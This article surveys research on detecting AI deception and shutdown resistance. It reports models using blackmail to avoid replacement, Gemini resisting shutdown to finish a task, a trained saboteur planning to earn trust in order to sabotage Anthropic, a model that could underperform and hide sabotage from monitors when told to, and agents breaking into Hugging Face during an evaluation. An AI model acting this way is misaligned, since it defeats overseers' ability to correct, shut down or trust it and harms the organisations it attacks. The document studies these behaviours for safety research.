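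Readers of the DeepMind post also disagreed about whether a drive to complete tasks is reassuring. One argued that people have long worried about exactly this, since avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal and a model could rediscover that each time somebody gives it a task. A member of the team replied that a goal taken from the instructions is much safer than one the model carries between situations, because people can override the instructed goal by adding a rule. Another reader cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models used blackmail to avoid replacement, although they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Experiments in the maths environment can't show whether models want to survive in that situation.

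### Testing deception detectors without known intentions

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples in which they know what the model intended. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have such examples. The paper focuses on detecting strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

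Misleading behaviour need not be strategic. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play. It may want to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit. They think a model trained to give wrong answers to anybody called Alice has probably just learned a habit too.

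In many tests, the model has to play a role, which makes its intentions harder to judge. In one, it plays a guard who has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its false answer as a scene, with descriptions of its own posture and voice, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it may have been mistaken about its identity rather than lying. After the prompts with fictional roles, however, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

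Mislabelled test data can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose a test contains 100 false answers labelled as deceptive, but 60 of them are role-play. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag only the other 40 and score 40%, while a detector that flags every false statement would score 100%.

Smith and colleagues argue that planting the behaviour does not solve the problem, because the beliefs and motives of a model with planted behaviour are just as hard to establish. In AuditBench, for example, the models learn to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, and the instructions during the audit identify them as PRISM-4. A model that favours Russia in this role may have a goal, but it may also have a habit or be playing a character. The difference hardly matters for predicting what PRISM-4 will say, but it matters for judging whether a method that catches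 PRISM-4 would also catch a model with a goal of its own.

### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Researchers could instead label an answer as deceptive when the model states an intention to deceive in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Reading this reasoning can also distinguish between goals that lead to the same action. One of the saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues refused an unauthorised order to deploy an AI model outside the company, as a loyal model would have. In its reasoning, it wrote that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that refusing might earn it trust to exploit later.

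But written reasoning is also an utterance, shaped by the computation that leads to the answer, the kind of text that training rewarded, and whatever the model has inferred about who will read it. This saboteur had trained on documents describing how Claude decides to sabotage Anthropic, so it may partly have been repeating them. Confessions can also be false. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, which led the auditing agent to pursue false leads.

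The DeepMind team drew hypotheses from Gemini's reasoning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. The team then changed the instructions to test whether the conflict with the task caused the resistance.

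Clean reasoning is good evidence of innocence only if a guilty model would probably have written something incriminating. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is underperforming on purpose, and an innocent model never writes anything incriminating. If a guilty model does so 80% of the time, clean reasoning lowers the probability of guilt to 2%. If it does so only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 8%. Smith and colleagues point out that labels based on reasoning have the same weakness, because a deceptive model is labeled honest whenever its reasoning doesn't mention the deception.

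This evidence appears to be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The trade publication Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes hide sabotage. These results show what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI also found that it was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But when a model has more control over its reasoning, the absence of incriminating information there is weaker evidence that the model has no hidden goal.

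Investigators of a real incident may have to infer a motive from whatever records remain. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the behaviour of OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the agents wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The noze article also reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.
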